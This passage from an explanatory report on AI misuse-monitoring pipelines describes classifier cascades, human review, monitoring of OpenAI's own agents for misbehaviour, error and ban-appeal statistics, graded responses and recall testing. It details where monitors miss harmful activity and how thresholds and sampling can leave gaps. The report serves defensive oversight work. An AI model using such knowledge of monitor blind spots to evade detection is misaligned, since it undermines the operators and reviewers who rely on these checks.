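Google has separate products for single requests and events. Model Armor checks prompts and responses for problems such as prompt injection while the agent is working, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing new capabilities for enabling defenders and securing AI innovation*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes another service that looks for specific signs of attack, such as a tool that hides data inside other files. This service reports to the same security console as Agent Anomaly Detection,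 so an analyst can compare a suspicious event with the verdict on the session.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's pipelines

Anthropic's pipeline starts with hash matching and classifiers, then uses summaries of accounts, and ends with investigators who compare activity such as sudden spikes with typical use. *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) says Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Hash matching, the simplest rule, accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%. A classifier accounted for another 2,018, which involved new images that hash matching would have missed because they weren't on any list of known images.

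In the planned system for business customers, the automated analysis sends its flags to the customer's own reviewers, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the records. These reviewers can find out more easily than Anthropic could whether a colleague had permission, which Snowflake's reviewers needed to know in most cases. However, Anthropic needs to know which flags were wrong to adjust its thresholds, and it may not find out unless customers report them.

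OpenAI's pipeline for Astra checks every conversation for biological and cyber misuse in two stages. Fast classifiers detect whether the content concerns either subject. If any of them flags it, a language model trained on OpenAI's safety rules assigns the answer to a risk category and blocks it if the risk is high. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may then get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a human one.

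OpenAI hypothesizes that someone building a biological weapon would need repeated help over many steps, so it is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer. If a monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each of five necessary requests, it would catch at least one 97% of the time. The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, since whatever made the monitor miss one request could make it miss the next.

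OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its monitoring of its own agents after the Hugging Face incident. Classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token, then pass possible problems to increasingly expensive automated investigators.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, although the share varies widely. Anthropic's weapons classifiers add about 1%. The classifiers judge a single conversation for a few specific harms, while OpenAI's investigators search long records for many kinds of misbehaviour, so the two aren't equivalent.

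### Published error rates

None of the three companies has published enough to calculate the recall and false-positive rate of its whole pipeline. Google's overview of Agent Anomaly Detection gives no error rates. OpenAI reports how its misuse monitor performs on a deliberately difficult test set, which includes borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators and synthetic examples. These results can't be converted into a false-alarm rate for ordinary users.

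The system card includes an outside test of Astra's biology safeguards by SecureBio. The model and its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. If 1 biology request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of Astra's refusals would be correct. The test covers single requests and doesn't measure how well OpenAI detects patterns across an account.

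Anthropic's published figures on appeals give some indication of how often it bans accounts wrongly. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About 11% of appeals succeeded, which overturned 0.4% of all bans.

The true share of wrong bans is probably between 0.4% and 11%. Some people who lose an account unfairly never appeal, so 0.4% is likely too low. People with a good case are more likely to appeal than spammers with thousands of disposable accounts, so 11% is likely too high. The bans also include accounts from unsupported countries, and banning those has little to do with detecting harmful behaviour.

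Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, so the number rose almost eightfold in six months. That could reflect more misuse, more users or stricter detection. Ban and appeal counts also contain no information about recall, because accounts that should have been banned but weren't appear in neither.

### Graded responses

A pipeline can respond to weak evidence with mild measures and save severe ones for strong evidence. Let p be the probability that an account is misusing the model, H the further harm it would do, s the share of that harm that a response prevents, and W the cost of the response to a harmless customer. The expected cost of a response is:

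p × (1 − s) × H + (1 − p) × W

Suppose H is $1,000. With these invented values for s and W, each response is the cheapest over some range of probabilities:

| Response | Harm prevented | Cost to a harmless customer | Cheapest if the probability of misuse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0% | $0 | below 0.5% |
| Warn | 20% | $1 | 0.5% to 3% |
| Slow down | 50% | $10 | 3% to 9% |
| Pause for review | 90% | $50 | 9% to 82% |
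| Suspend | 100% | $500 | above 82% |

An operator who thinks the probability is 49% should pause the account. If a correlation between the signals had inflated that estimate and the true probability was 4.5%, slowing the account down would have been enough. Such mistakes do less damage when the operator has several possible responses, because a moderate error usually leads to a response one step too severe or too mild rather than straight to a suspension.

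The table leaves out what each response reveals to the user. A pause gives reviewers time to collect more evidence. A warning gives an honest user the chance to explain, but a dishonest user learns from it that the operator has noticed something. The operator may therefore prefer to keep watching an account quietly if it suspects a larger campaign and the harm so far is small.

OpenAI's measures against risky accounts include extra monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to apply for verified access, loss of advanced biology or cyber abilities, and suspension. Anthropic can disable the computer-use feature for accounts that show signs of misuse, which removes the most relevant risk but leaves the rest of the service available. Its warnings to business customers depend on how much of the activity across their whole account breaks its rules. It may also put an entire organisation on hold because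 of unusual activity, including members whose own accounts are in good standing. Those members can then request a review.

When Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a conversation, users of some products can resume it, as with OpenAI's trajectory monitor. Conversations that the monitor stops in the API can't be resumed. A false alarm there could destroy hours of an agent's work, so the operator would need stronger evidence to justify stopping a conversation.

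### Testing the whole pipeline

Reviewers' verdicts are the easiest feedback to get, but they cover only what the pipeline flagged. If engineers raise a threshold whenever reviewers complain about false alarms, precision will improve, but nobody will notice the harmful requests that no longer reach the reviewers. The operator therefore also needs tests that measure recall.

A fair comparison of two pipelines uses the same review budget for both, measured in hours instead of flags, because accounts take longer to review than requests. With 40 hours a day, reviewers could check 480 requests at five minutes each or 80 accounts at half an hour each. At the 8% precision from the screening example, about 38 of the requests would be harmful. If 20% of the flagged accounts are misusing the model, the reviewers would find about 16 such accounts.

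The operator can compare these numbers only after choosing a single outcome to measure, such as the number of misusing accounts found. If the 100 harmful requests a day come from 20 accounts that send five each, the 38 confirmed requests would typically lead to about 18 of the accounts, slightly more than reviewing accounts directly would find. If the harm were visible only in the pattern of requests, reviewing individual requests would find none of the accounts. The best split of the budget therefore depends on which harms the operator most wants to stop.

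Planted test cases can show where the pipeline loses harmful activity. Staff carry out harmful tasks on test accounts, with simulated targets, and follow each case through the stages. Out of 100 cases, the log might record 95 completely, the initial checks might flag 86 of those, and the language model might send 74 of the flagged cases to reviewers, who might confirm 65. Every stage keeps more than 85% of what it receives, yet the pipeline misses 35 of the 100 cases. With a sample of this size, the true recall could plausibly be between 55% and 74%.

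Planted cases cover only the kinds of harm that staff have thought of, and resemble real misuse only as far as staff can imitate it. They should also be few compared with the real flags. If half the cases that reach reviewers are planted, reviewers will come to expect harm and may find more of it than they otherwise would.

Staff can use the same cases to measure the time to detection, from the first harmful action to the operator's response. An average over the detected cases can be misleading because it leaves out the missed ones. Suppose staff plant ten campaigns, and the pipeline detects two after one day, two after two days, one after three days and the other five never. The average delay for the detected campaigns is 1.8 days, even though the pipeline missed half of the campaigns. Reporting that it detected 20% within a day and 50% within three days is more informative, because these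 percentages are out of all ten campaigns.

Harm that nobody thought to plant as a test case has to be found in other ways, such as through reports from outside. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports as a counterpart to the company's own detection systems. If outsiders are often the first to report serious cases, the pipeline is probably missing a lot.

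The operator can also audit traffic that the pipeline didn't flag, using the careful check to reduce the reviewers' work. In the screening example, the cheap check leaves about 9.9 million requests a day unflagged. Suppose the careful check reads 5,000 of these at random and passes about 50 to reviewers. If the cheap check misses only five harmful requests a day, as assumed, the audit would find one about every 14 months. If it misses 5,000 a day, the audit would find two or three every day, and engineers would know within a week that the cheap check was failing. This audit is too small to measure a good pipeline's recall, but it can reveal a very bad pipeline with a modest amount of work.

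Some of the sample should consist of whole accounts. Reviewers should choose some of these at random from accounts with no flags, because those would include the accounts behind any campaign that the pipeline has never detected.
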